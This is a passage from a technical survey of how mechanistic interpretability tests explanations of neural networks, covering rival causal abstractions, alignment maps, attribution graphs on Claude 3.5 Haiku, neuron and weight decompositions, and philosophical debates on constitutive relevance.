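Simply measuring the distance from natural activations would give the wrong answer here. In the space of $s$, $d$ and $a$, natural activations lie on the line through (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The patch to $a$ is 0.71 from this line and the mixed patch is 0.61 from it, so a search that penalised distance would select the mixed patch. If the experimenter leaves out $s$, which has no influence on the output, the distances become 0 for the patch to $a$ and 0.5 for the mixed patch.

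Grant and colleagues tried both kinds of penalty. A general penalty, added to the search in Alpaca's setting, brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. The second kind, which penalises departures only along causal dimensions, made interventions work better on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks. They present the method as a first step. In the toy network, a penalty of the second kind would favour $a$ only if the experimenter already knew that $s$ has no influence on the output and that $d$ does.

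## When many explanations pass the same tests

Wu and colleagues defended the mixed direction in Makelov and colleagues' toy network by arguing that the network has more than one correct causal abstraction. If this is common, then passing an intervention test supports an explanation without ruling out its rivals. One group counted the rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively, and another proved that nearly any algorithm can pass if the experimenter is free enough in how she translates a network's activations.

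### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to compute logic gates and looked for every explanation that met the field's usual standards. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs $A$ and $B$ is 1. An explanation here is a way of building XOR from simpler gates, together with the neurons that hold the intermediate values.

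Some researchers find a circuit and then interpret it, as Wang and colleagues did for indirect objects. In the XOR network this takes two steps:

1. Delete some neurons and connections and run the rest as a network of its own. If it still gives the right answer every time, it counts as a circuit.
2. For each neuron in the circuit, choose a cut that divides its activations into 0s and 1s. Then find a gate that produces those values from the values of the neurons that feed into it.

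Others start from an algorithm and look for its location, as Wu and colleagues did in Alpaca:

1. Write down a formula for XOR, such as "$A$ or $B$, but not both".
2. Try assigning its intermediate gates to every possible group of neurons, and keep the assignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

When Méloux and colleagues started from circuits, they found 85 that compute XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. When they started from algorithms, they tested only two formulas, but both fitted, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

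As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left fewer neurons idle, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

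They could not exhaustively search a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, so they searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these can be joined to all the earlier layers, so the full network has at least as many valid circuits.

### Which of these explanations really differ

The totals overstate the disagreement. A circuit does not have to be minimal to count, so adding an idle connection to a valid circuit gives another valid circuit. Some of the formulas are also the same explanation with different labels. In a second XOR network, which Méloux and colleagues describe in more detail, four of 56 formulas fitted, including these two:

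$$\lnot(A \land B) \land (A \lor B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lnot\big((A \land B) \lor \lnot(A \lor B)\big).$$

Exchanging 0 and 1 in both intermediate values turns one formula into the other, and the search placed both formulas on the same neurons. Explanations differ more substantially when they use different neurons, since either of two neurons in the first hidden layer could hold the value of $A \lor B$.

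The number of interpretations per circuit needs a similar correction. One circuit in this network has 24 interpretations, but these use only six different sets of cuts. The remaining differences are between gates whose outputs differ only for combinations of values that never occur. For example, one neuron receives two values, the first representing "not both inputs are 1" and the second "neither input is 1". One interpretation treats the neuron as an OR gate, and another treats it as a copy of the first value. The two differ only if "neither" is true while "not both" is false, which no input can produce.

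The six sets of cuts represent different claims. Suppose a neuron's activation is $A + B$, so it takes the values 0, 1 and 2. With a cut at 0.5 it is an OR gate, and with a cut at 1.5 it is an AND gate. Similarly, in half of the 24 interpretations one neuron computes "not both", and in the other half it computes "neither".

The circuit-first search accepts so many interpretations partly because it never patches anything. Interventions could rule out some of them. In the earlier network with $a = x$, $b = x$ and $y = \min(1, a + b)$, the circuits $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ both reproduce the output perfectly. But if we set $a$ to 0 when $x = 1$, the full network still outputs 1, while the circuit $\{a\}$ outputs 0. The circuit $\{b\}$ fails in the same way when we set $b$ to 0, and only $\{a, b\}$ always agrees with the network. This is the completeness test from the work on indirect objects.

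An experimenter can also intervene outside the circuit. Setting $b$ to 1 when $x = 0$ changes the network's output, which should not happen if $\{a\}$ is the whole mechanism.

Both kinds of comparison work best with values that the network actually produces. If we set $a$ to 100, the network and every circuit that contains $a$ output 1, so the test cannot distinguish between those circuits. Extreme values outside the circuit can instead make almost any circuit fail the test, since setting a neuron to 1,000 changes the output by 1 even if its weight to the output is only 0.001. The matching condition therefore matters for choosing between circuits as well as for testing single parts.

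### Aligning any network with any algorithm

The algorithm-first search already uses interventions, so a stricter interventional test will not solve its problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed how serious the problem becomes when the search is not limited to whole neurons. Distributed alignment search considers only rotations of a layer's activations, but the theory of causal abstraction permits any alignment map, meaning any reversible function that gives each activation new coordinates.

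Sutter and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm and any network, some alignment map gives perfect results on every interchange intervention, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
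- The network solves the task, so that it gives the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

A small example shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose a network has four possible inputs, numbered 1 to 4, and a hidden layer of two neurons. Let the map give the activation for input $i$ the coordinates $(i, i)$, so that each coordinate alone identifies the input. Patching the first coordinate from input 4 into input 1 gives $(4, 1)$, which no input produces. The map can therefore convert $(4, 1)$ back into any activation that is not yet in use. We pick one that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts for this swap.

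Once we have picked an activation for each of the 12 mismatched pairs like $(4, 1)$, the accuracy is 100%. We can make a different algorithm fit just by picking different activations. The map is a lookup table that contains the result of every swap, so the network has not computed the algorithm's intermediate variable.

The patched coordinate meets the matching condition, since 4 is an ordinary value for it. But when the map converts $(4, 1)$ back, the activation that enters the network may be unlike any that real inputs cause. The mixed direction in the toy network had the same weakness, and here the experimenter has far more freedom to exploit it.

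### Experiments with trained and untrained networks

Because a proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps by gradient descent, using a type of neural network whose computation can be run backwards. In their first task, a network judged whether two pairs of objects are alike. When the maps were rotations, accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer for algorithms that first check whether a pair matches, as if the network no longer stored that information separately. With the more flexible maps, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. The most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy even in a network with random weights.

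For one algorithm, however, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. This algorithm stores a copy of the first object and works out the answer from that copy. Further experiments suggested that the network does carry the identity of the first object, so Sutter and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the limited capacity of their maps. The theorem's perfect map can evidently be hard to learn even in a small network.

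They also tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models ever learn the task, but flexible maps aligned the algorithm with all the models, and alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size.

The theorem does not cover the untrained models, because they do not solve the task. They can still get perfect scores because interchange intervention accuracy is based on patched runs, in which the map can supply an activation that leads to the right answer. The map cannot improve the model's ordinary answers, because converting an activation and converting it back cancel out when the experimenter patches nothing. Comparing the score with the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs would therefore expose the problem.

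The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task at around step 3,000. The most flexible map was almost perfect from the start of training, while simpler non-linear maps became perfect only as training went on. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. So the success of simple maps, unlike that of flexible ones, seems to depend on what the model has learned.

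### Relevance and computation

These results threaten some of an experimenter's conclusions more than others. Two of the theorem's assumptions resemble the two halves of mutual manipulability, applied to a whole layer. The first is that different inputs produce different activations, so the layer passes the top-down test. The second is that each output can be produced by some activation, so some change to the layer changes the output, as Craver's bottom-up test requires. The theorem thus starts from layers that are already relevant and shows that an unrestricted map can make them appear to carry out any algorithm.

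This problem doesn't affect tests on a part that the experimenter chose beforehand, such as a neuron or an attention head, because these tests don't map an algorithm onto the network. If silencing a head changes the answer and the head's output varies with the input, the head is relevant whichever algorithm best describes it. In the XOR example, patching the neuron that holds $A \lor B$ changes the output whether we call its value $A \lor B$ or $\lnot(A \lor B)$.

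Parts found by a search are more vulnerable. A coordinate of a flexible map can pass every relevance test merely because of how the map converts it back into activations. In that case, the claim that the coordinate is a component fails along with the claim about what it computes. Learned directions are somewhat safer because a rotation has much less freedom, although the mixed direction shows that they can fail too.

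Rival circuits mainly cast doubt on conclusions about irrelevance, as the varying results of ACDC already suggested. Testing each neuron in the full network avoids this problem because the result does not depend on which circuit a search returns, though the test may leave a neuron's relevance undecided.

### Restricting the maps and changing the inputs

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. This blocks the proof, and most researchers do it already. The restriction is justified if networks store information linearly, but the experimenter has to support that hypothesis independently. Some information may be stored nonlinearly, and linear maps would miss it. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear results for Pythia, but admit they cannot give a formal reason. Their linear maps, too, sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

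They compare the problem with an older debate about probes. A powerful enough probe can learn a task itself instead of revealing what a network knows, and researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. As with learned directions, a comparison with random weights is a useful control. For the largest Pythia model, the trained and untrained versions would have nearly the same accuracy with the most flexible map but substantially different accuracy with a rotation.

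A second safeguard is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in training and testing, accuracy was low, as one would expect of a lookup table. But the same maps had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so the test inputs must differ in a way that matters to the algorithm. Such tests rule out memorised alignments but not mixed directions, and several genuine alignments may also pass them.

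### When two explanations count as the same

Some of the remaining explanations may be the same explanation in different words. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the two XOR formulas above are plausibly equivalent, since relabelling the values turns one into the other, but an OR gate and an AND gate are not.

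Nobody can list every network that implements an algorithm, so they approximate the idea with a comparison of two models. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. They then take two variants of one model and one variant of the other, and check whether the two from the same model have more similar activations. If this happens in a share $p$ of the comparisons, the score is

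$$1 - |2p - 1|.$$

A score of 1 means variants of the same model are no more alike than variants of different models, and a score of 0 means the activations always distinguish the models.

To test the score, Sun and Toneva hand-coded six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one duplicate-finding algorithm averaged 0.01. Sun and Toneva also compared models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on the task of identifying indirect objects. Pairs within a family averaged 0.73 for one family and 0.92 for the other, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families.

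The hand-coded networks are the better evidence because their algorithms are known. Models in one family share a design and training data, which could make their activations similar even if they use different algorithms. The method also relies on recorded activations, so information that neither model uses could distort its results. Its variants are only as reliable as the circuits that determine which components may be altered.

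### Doing without a unique explanation

Méloux and colleagues point out that science often has several explanations of one phenomenon, and that these need not conflict if they serve different purposes or describe it at different levels of detail. For example, Alpaca can be accurately described in terms of both price comparisons and attention heads. Their XOR explanations are harder to reconcile because they all have the same purpose and level of detail. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

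They also consider giving up uniqueness and judging an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control the network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, reply that success on one set of inputs gives little reason to expect success on others unless the evidence has ruled out explanations that would fail there. If the sentiment and topic of a text always change together in the data, a direction that tracks both would look like a perfect sentiment direction until someone tried it on texts where sentiment and topic vary separately.

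They recommend stating which explanations an experiment cannot distinguish, and sorting claims by a scheme from Pearl with three levels:

| Level | Question | Example of what it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does $A$ vary with $B$? | A probe can detect refusal from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing $A$ change $B$? | Patching this layer changes how often the model refuses |
| Counterfactual | Would changing $A$ have changed $B$ in this case? | This change would have made the model refuse this prompt |

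Evidence at one level does not establish claims at a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the methods support. They inferred a claim's strength largely from verbs such as "encodes", which may just be customary in the field, so the figure measures ambiguous wording more than mistaken findings.

On one account, patching shows that a component is sufficient, on average, for changing the output, while a claim of necessity requires counterfactual evidence. The qualification about averages is right, because an average can hide opposite effects on different prompts. But counterfactuals about particular components are easier to test in a network than this account suggests. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with a head ablated and everything else computed as before, to see directly whether the output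 changes. It is harder to show that an explanation is unique, because no number of such runs on one head can rule out another route to the same answer.

How far an experimenter must narrow down the possible explanations depends on what she wants to do. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require only the right subspace for a group of related concepts, whichever axes describe it. Editing one item of knowledge without changing related items also requires the individual axes.

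## Attribution graphs: measuring features and then suppressing them

In the earlier examples, researchers tested either built-in parts of a network, such as attention heads, or subspaces they had searched for with a particular algorithm in mind. Attribution graphs start from features, which a second network learns before anyone has chosen a behaviour to explain. The researcher then picks one prompt, traces how the active features led to the answer, and suppresses or replaces some of them to check the result.

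### Features and the replacement model

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the neurons with features, which are the units of a transcoder. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input while keeping few units active at a time. Researchers label a feature mainly by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, and another might activate just before the model names a state capital.

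In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of feature activations at layer $\ell'$ and $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the weights with which they write to layer $\ell$, the predicted MLP output is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

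Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on active features. A feature's activation is never negative, and on most text it is zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, has 30 million features. About 235 of them are active at an average token.

Substituting these predictions for the MLPs produces a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence.

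To match the original model more closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. It keeps the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original's run and adds back the difference between each true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction as an "error node". The local model then gives exactly the original's output. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes would make up the difference however poor the transcoder was.

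### Building a graph for one prompt

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record which features are active at each token.
2. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the output.
3. Remove the features and connections with little influence on the output.
4. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
5. Suppress or inject groups of features in the original model, and compare the effects with the graph.

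With attention and normalisation fixed, the contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between them, through the residual stream and the attention heads. The contributions to a target add up to its total input. If "say Austin" receives 3 from "Texas", 2 from "capital" and −1 from elsewhere, for example, its input is 4, and it becomes active if 4 exceeds its threshold.

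The pruning in the third step is based on both direct influence on the output and indirect influence along longer paths. The default settings keep the features that account for roughly 80% of this influence, which usually reduces the number of features about tenfold.

Researchers have to group features because individual features tend to be very specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The component that researchers intervene on is therefore usually a group they put together, though they choose the groups before they measure the effects.

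### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku's answer to "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers Austin. It could reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or through a memorised direct association between Dallas and Austin.

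The graph contains both routes. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate others that prepare the model to say a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both promote "say Austin", which raises the probability of the answer. The shortcut consists of direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed each group in turn, including "Texas", and report that the main effects matched the graph, where "Texas" promotes "say Austin". Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to answer with words that were not capitals.

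For a more specific test, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The graph had the same shape, with "California" features in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". They then suppressed "Texas" on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features, and the model answered Sacramento. Swapping in features for places other than US states also changed the answer to match, though some had to be activated more strongly.

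Such clear results are not typical. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They judged this themselves, without a fixed criterion. They add that the published examples are successes, and that even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason the graphs fail is that they take attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because the name occurred earlier, but not why the model attended to it. Path patching does better here because it can trace what determines an induction head's attention.

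### Recording features and comparing prompts

A top-down test requires a comparison, because "Texas" features that are active on the Dallas prompt might be active on any question about a capital. The Oakland prompt provides that comparison. Lindsey and colleagues ran this prompt to find features to inject, but the result also shows that changing the city changes which state features are active.

"Capital" and "say a capital" have the same role in both graphs, so they are standing conditions for the contrast between Dallas and Oakland. An experimenter could test them top-down by asking for the state's governor instead. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares such prompts more systematically. It reports that early features (layer 6.3 on average) have a transfer rate of 64% when one place replaces another, and that features promoting particular answers appear later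 (layer 16.4 on average). The features that transfer cannot by themselves explain why the answers differ.

A single graph doesn't make this comparison. The formula for $A_{s \to t}$ has the same form as the product formula for patching, but it compares the source's activation with zero, not with its value on a second prompt. The graph therefore includes "capital", which patching between the two prompts would tend to miss. Lindsey and colleagues call many such features "boring". In arithmetic, for example, some features represent only that the prompt is about numbers, which is necessary for the answer but does not determine it. Ameisen and colleagues suggest excluding features that are present across a whole family of prompts, which would in effect add a top-down test.

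The same formula gives every inactive feature a contribution of zero, even when the feature's inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The graph for a question about Michael Jordan leaves out these suppressed features. The researchers found them by comparing that question with one about an unknown "Michael Batkin".

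An active feature may have no influence on the answer. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes two features in similar layers that both respond to the word "green" and promote related words. Both were active on a prompt that the model answered with "Green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing. The second feature fits the pattern of a sterile effect, unless other features compensated for its loss.

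### Suppressing and injecting features

Suppressing a feature is the inhibitory test, and injecting one is the excitatory test. The California swap does both at once. It is the best evidence in the Dallas example because the graph predicts a specific answer, Sacramento, which general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce.

Suppression alone usually supports vaguer predictions, as an experiment on Haiku's arithmetic shows. The model computes 36 + 59 partly through features for the final digits and partly through features for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for the 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. If suppressing the 9 had likewise made the model add 6 and 6, the answer would have been 92, but it was 91. The experiments confirm that the digit features affect the answer's last digit, but they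 don't show what the model computes without them.

It is doubtful whether these tests satisfy Matching. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value rather than to zero. No input could produce a negative value, because features are never negative. Zero would have been ordinary, since any given feature is inactive on most text. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that setting a feature to zero is often too weak to change the output meaningfully, and that they often inject features at well above their typical activations.

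The difference matters when a network has more than one route to an answer. Suppose that "Texas" adds 4 to the score for Austin, the shortcut from "Dallas" adds 3, and the next-best answer scores 2. Setting "Texas" to zero leaves Austin with 3, so the answer does not change. Setting it to the negative of its original value leaves Austin with −1, so the answer changes. Because the negative value also offsets the shortcut's contribution, it can make "Texas" look necessary when the model could have answered without it.

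Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need such strong interventions because the features capture only part of each mechanism. If other features and the error nodes also carry the information that Dallas is in Texas, zeroing the labelled group leaves much of it intact. That is plausible, but a strong enough intervention might also change the answer through a route that ordinary inputs never use. In an experiment on acronyms, reversing the feature that promotes "A" as the middle letter had only a minor effect, while multiplying its value by −5 had a clear effect. Reporting the effect at every strength, starting with the range that real prompts produce, would show how much of the evidence depends on abnormal values.

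The interventions also confirm some of the graph's predictions almost automatically. The researchers fix the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer at their altered values, keep the attention patterns from the original run, and then run the later layers. Suppose the graph shows $A$ exciting $B$, $B$ exciting $C$, and $C$ promoting a word. With attention fixed, the effect of $A$ on $B$ is linear and follows from known weights, so suppressing $A$ nearly always lowers $B$. Only the effects on $C$ and on the word really test the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

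Ameisen and colleagues typically try an intervention at several layers and use the one with the largest effect. This is reasonable for testing whether a group of features can affect the answer at all, but it exaggerates the group's usual influence. Tuning interventions on random groups in the same way would give a fairer baseline.

### Whether a feature is part of the original model

The suppression and injection experiments change the original model's activations, so their effects on its answers are real. But the features are part of the transcoder. A feature reads the residual stream in one direction and writes to the MLP outputs in others. The top-down test measures what the feature reads and the bottom-up tests change what it writes, but the original model need not contain any single quantity that links the two.

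This resembles the mixed direction in Makelov and colleagues' toy network, which varied with the input because of one unit and affected the output because of another. Unlike the mixed direction, a transcoder has a safeguard, because it is trained to make what its features write match the MLPs' actual outputs. But the match is imperfect, and the largest transcoder for Haiku has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

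Even a perfect match would not guarantee that the connections are right. In networks A and B from the discussion of path patching, units $a$ and $b$ both equal the input $x$, but in B the value reaches $b$ through $a$. A cross-layer transcoder could reproduce both units in either network with a single feature that equals $x$ and writes to each unit. In the resulting graph, $b$ would get its value directly from that feature, which is right for A but wrong for B. The penalty on active features favours this single feature over two features in sequence.

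*cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, an account of a one-week research project, found this kind of error in a toy model with a known mechanism. The transcoder represented multi-step computations as sums of single-step ones, and common sparsity penalties could encourage this. This especially matters for the Dallas example, where the question is whether the model takes one step or two. But the error would tend to hide an intermediate step, so it does not explain why the graph contains "Texas".

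Ameisen and colleagues recognise the problem. They compared cross-layer transcoders with transcoders trained separately for each layer on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The separate transcoders showed a path through seven features related to Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version collapsed this path into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but misleading if the original model strengthens the signal layer by layer.

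They also measured how well the local replacement model predicts the effects of interventions on the original. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. In a separate test on 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. The graphs are therefore useful for choosing which components to test, and they predict nearby effects more reliably than effects through long chains.

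### Neurons and weights as alternatives

Other researchers can now build such graphs with *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library that builds a graph from a single prompt and works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It lets users set any feature to any value, so it is up to the experimenter to stay within the feature's natural range. A 2025 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread adds a way to break attention into interpretable steps, which the original graphs left out.

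In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether researchers need learned features. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". Earlier comparisons had used an MLP's output as the neuron baseline. Arora and colleagues used the activations of its hidden neurons instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

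They then scored each neuron $v$ by

$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $x$ and $x'$ differ in whether the subject is singular or plural and $m$ is the logit difference between the two verb forms. This is attribution patching with a different gradient, which they compute after replacing the network's nonlinear operations with linear approximations. Unlike the contributions in an attribution graph, the score contains a comparison between two inputs.

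In the original model, about 200 MLP neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the preference for the right verb when all other MLP neurons were set to their average values. Setting the circuit's own neurons to their averages instead removed almost all of the preference. These neuron circuits were as small and faithful as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. The comparison does not cover cross-layer transcoders, and subject-verb agreement is a simple task, but Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons in a Llama model for the steps from city to state to capital, and steering these neurons changed the answer.

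Neurons already belong to the original model, and they need no error nodes. They can still be hard to label, because even a small circuit can consist of neurons that each do several unrelated things.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the network's weights instead of its activations. They object that transcoders compute a different kind of function from the network they imitate, which makes it hard to relate a graph to the weights that do the work. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts plus a small remainder:

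$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

The parts and the remainder always add up to the network's weights. But a matrix can be written as a sum in many ways, so this alone does not identify the right parts. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore train a function that predicts, for each input, which parts the network needs. They penalise it for marking many parts as important, then ablate the rest, fully or partially, in whatever combination changes the output most. The output should stay roughly the same under every such combination.

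This demanding inhibitory test detects cases where removing either of two parts is harmless but removing both is not. It may still leave out a redundant part, because marking one of the two as important is enough to protect the output.

The weights do not change with the input, so a top-down test has to measure what each part does with the activations it receives. Given an activation $x$, a part contributes $(V_c^{\top}x)\,U_c$, and an experimenter can compare the number $V_c^{\top}x$ on two prompts.

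The method applies to any weight matrix, including those in attention, where Bushnaq and colleagues used it to find computations that several heads share. So far they have applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. As a first practical test, they used their knowledge of the parts to edit by hand how this model predicts emoticons.

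## Whether passing the tests shows constitution or only causal mediation

These methods all change something inside a network and measure the effect on its output, so they directly test causation. But Craver introduced constitutive relevance as a relation between a whole and its parts, distinct from causation. Philosophers disagree about whether a part that passes the revised tests is constitutively relevant to the phenomenon or only a causal link between an input and an output.

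### Causal betweenness

Craver and colleagues distinguish the evidence that a part is relevant from what makes it relevant. In their account, the matched experiments supply the evidence. They propose that causal betweenness makes a part relevant, meaning that the input helps to produce the part's activity and that activity helps to produce the output. They accept that constitutive relevance then "amounts to a kind of causal mediation".

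They still distinguish parts from causes. On their account, the worm's reversal just is the organised series of events between the tap and the backward movement. The ALML neuron's firing belongs to that series, so it is part of the reversal and cannot cause it. The firing can still cause the backward movement, which comes later.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025) object that this gives up the two things that made the original theory attractive. One was a distinct, non-causal kind of explanation. If the phenomenon is the way the output depends on the input, then tapping the worm's head does not change the phenomenon, and changing it would take something like rewiring the worm's brain. The part depends on the input and the output depends on the part, but the whole and the part do not depend on each other. Finding components is then the same as finding causes, for which other methods already exist.

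The 2021 criterion also loses any way to identify non-components. Baumgartner and Casini give an example from the debate about whether thinking can extend beyond the body, in which some philosophers have used the criterion to argue that a wearable holographic device is part of a user's cognitive process. A criterion that can confirm components but never exclude anything is bound to favour their side. This objection matters more to interpretability researchers than the first, since they usually want to know which parts of a network they can ignore.

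### What "between" could mean

Baumgartner and Casini also find the central term ambiguous. It might mean only that a causal path runs from the input through the part to the output. In that case the top-down test and either of the bottom-up tests would be enough, and Matching would have no purpose.

It might instead require a process, in which some change to the input changes the part and that change in turn changes the output. A path can exist without such a process. For example, brushing a worm's head changes the ALML neuron's firing rate, and extreme firing rates can kill the neuron, but brushing cannot kill it. Matching seems intended to exclude such cases. On this reading, a component has to lie on an active route, a path along which a change in the input changes the output while background conditions stay fixed.

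Pedalling does not affect the bicycle's bottom bracket, so neither reading includes it, although Craver and colleagues count it as a component. They could count anything that influences the process as a component, but then gravity and road friction would be components of cycling. Restricting components to parts of the bicycle would exclude these, but it would bring back the whole system $S$, which the revision had removed. Baumgartner and Casini add that Craver's own book excluded background conditions, such as the beating of the heart while a person completes words in a memory test.

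This dilemma is less serious for a neural network, because its architecture specifies which activations and weights belong to it. An experimenter can therefore exclude the computer's power supply without intervening on the network as a whole. Limiting the candidates to parts of the network still leaves a very long list, though, because nearly every weight is a standing condition.

### A part that passes every test but transmits nothing

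Baumgartner and Casini argue against the criterion mainly with a small system in which a part meets all four conditions without lying on an active route. The input $x$ can affect the output $y$ along two paths, one through the part $p$ and the other through a second link $q$. All four variables are 0 or 1. The rules for $p$ and $y$ depend on which of three background contexts the system is in, while $q = x$ in all three. The rules are as follows, with numbers in place of Baumgartner and Casini's logical symbols.

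| Context | Part | Output | Experiment on $p$ that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $p = 1$ | $y = q \cdot p$ | Inhibitory: at $x = 1$, setting $p$ to 0 lowers $y$ from 1 to 0 |
| 2 | $p = 0$ | $y = p$ | Excitatory: setting $p$ to 1 raises $y$ from 0 to 1 |
| 3 | $p = x$ | $y = q$ | Top-down: when $x$ goes from 0 to 1, so do $p$ and $y$ |

In context 3, $p$ takes the values imposed on it in contexts 1 and 2, so Matching holds too. But the input has no effect on $p$ in contexts 1 and 2, and $p$ has no effect on the output in context 3, so the input never influences the output through $p$. $p$ behaves like the four-unit network's standing condition $k$ in context 1, its unused unit $d$ in context 2 and its sterile effect $s$ in context 3.

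A defender of the criterion could object that $y$ is always 0 in context 2, so if the phenomenon is that the system copies its input, context 2 contains nothing to explain. Craver's 2007 wording limited both tests to the conditions that the explanation is about, which would rule out the excitatory experiment. However, changing the rule in context 2 to $y = \max(p, q)$ restores the counterexample, because the system then copies its input in every context, and setting $p$ to 1 at $x = 0$ still produces the output.

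A better defence is to require all the experiments to take place in the same context, since $p$ passes only one experiment in each context. The top-down test must then compare two inputs, because $p$ is always active in context 1. An experimenter who only checked whether $p$ was active there when $x$ and $y$ were both 1 would find that it was.

Baumgartner and Casini recommend an existing test for what Woodward calls a contributing cause. The experimenter blocks one path by holding its middle link fixed, changes the input, and sees whether the output changes. Changing $x$ does not affect $y$ in any context when $q$ is fixed, but it does in context 3 when $p$ is fixed at 0. On the process reading, then, $q$ is a component and $p$ is not.

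### Patching within one context

Activation patching gives the same result, though this use of the example is an illustration, not a published finding. Patching $p$ from a run with $x = 1$ into a run with $x = 0$ gives $p$ the value it would have if $x$ were 1, while $q$ keeps its old value. The output is the same as in the recommended test, which changes $x$ from 0 to 1 while holding $q$ at 0.

The product formula for patching shows why the result is always null:

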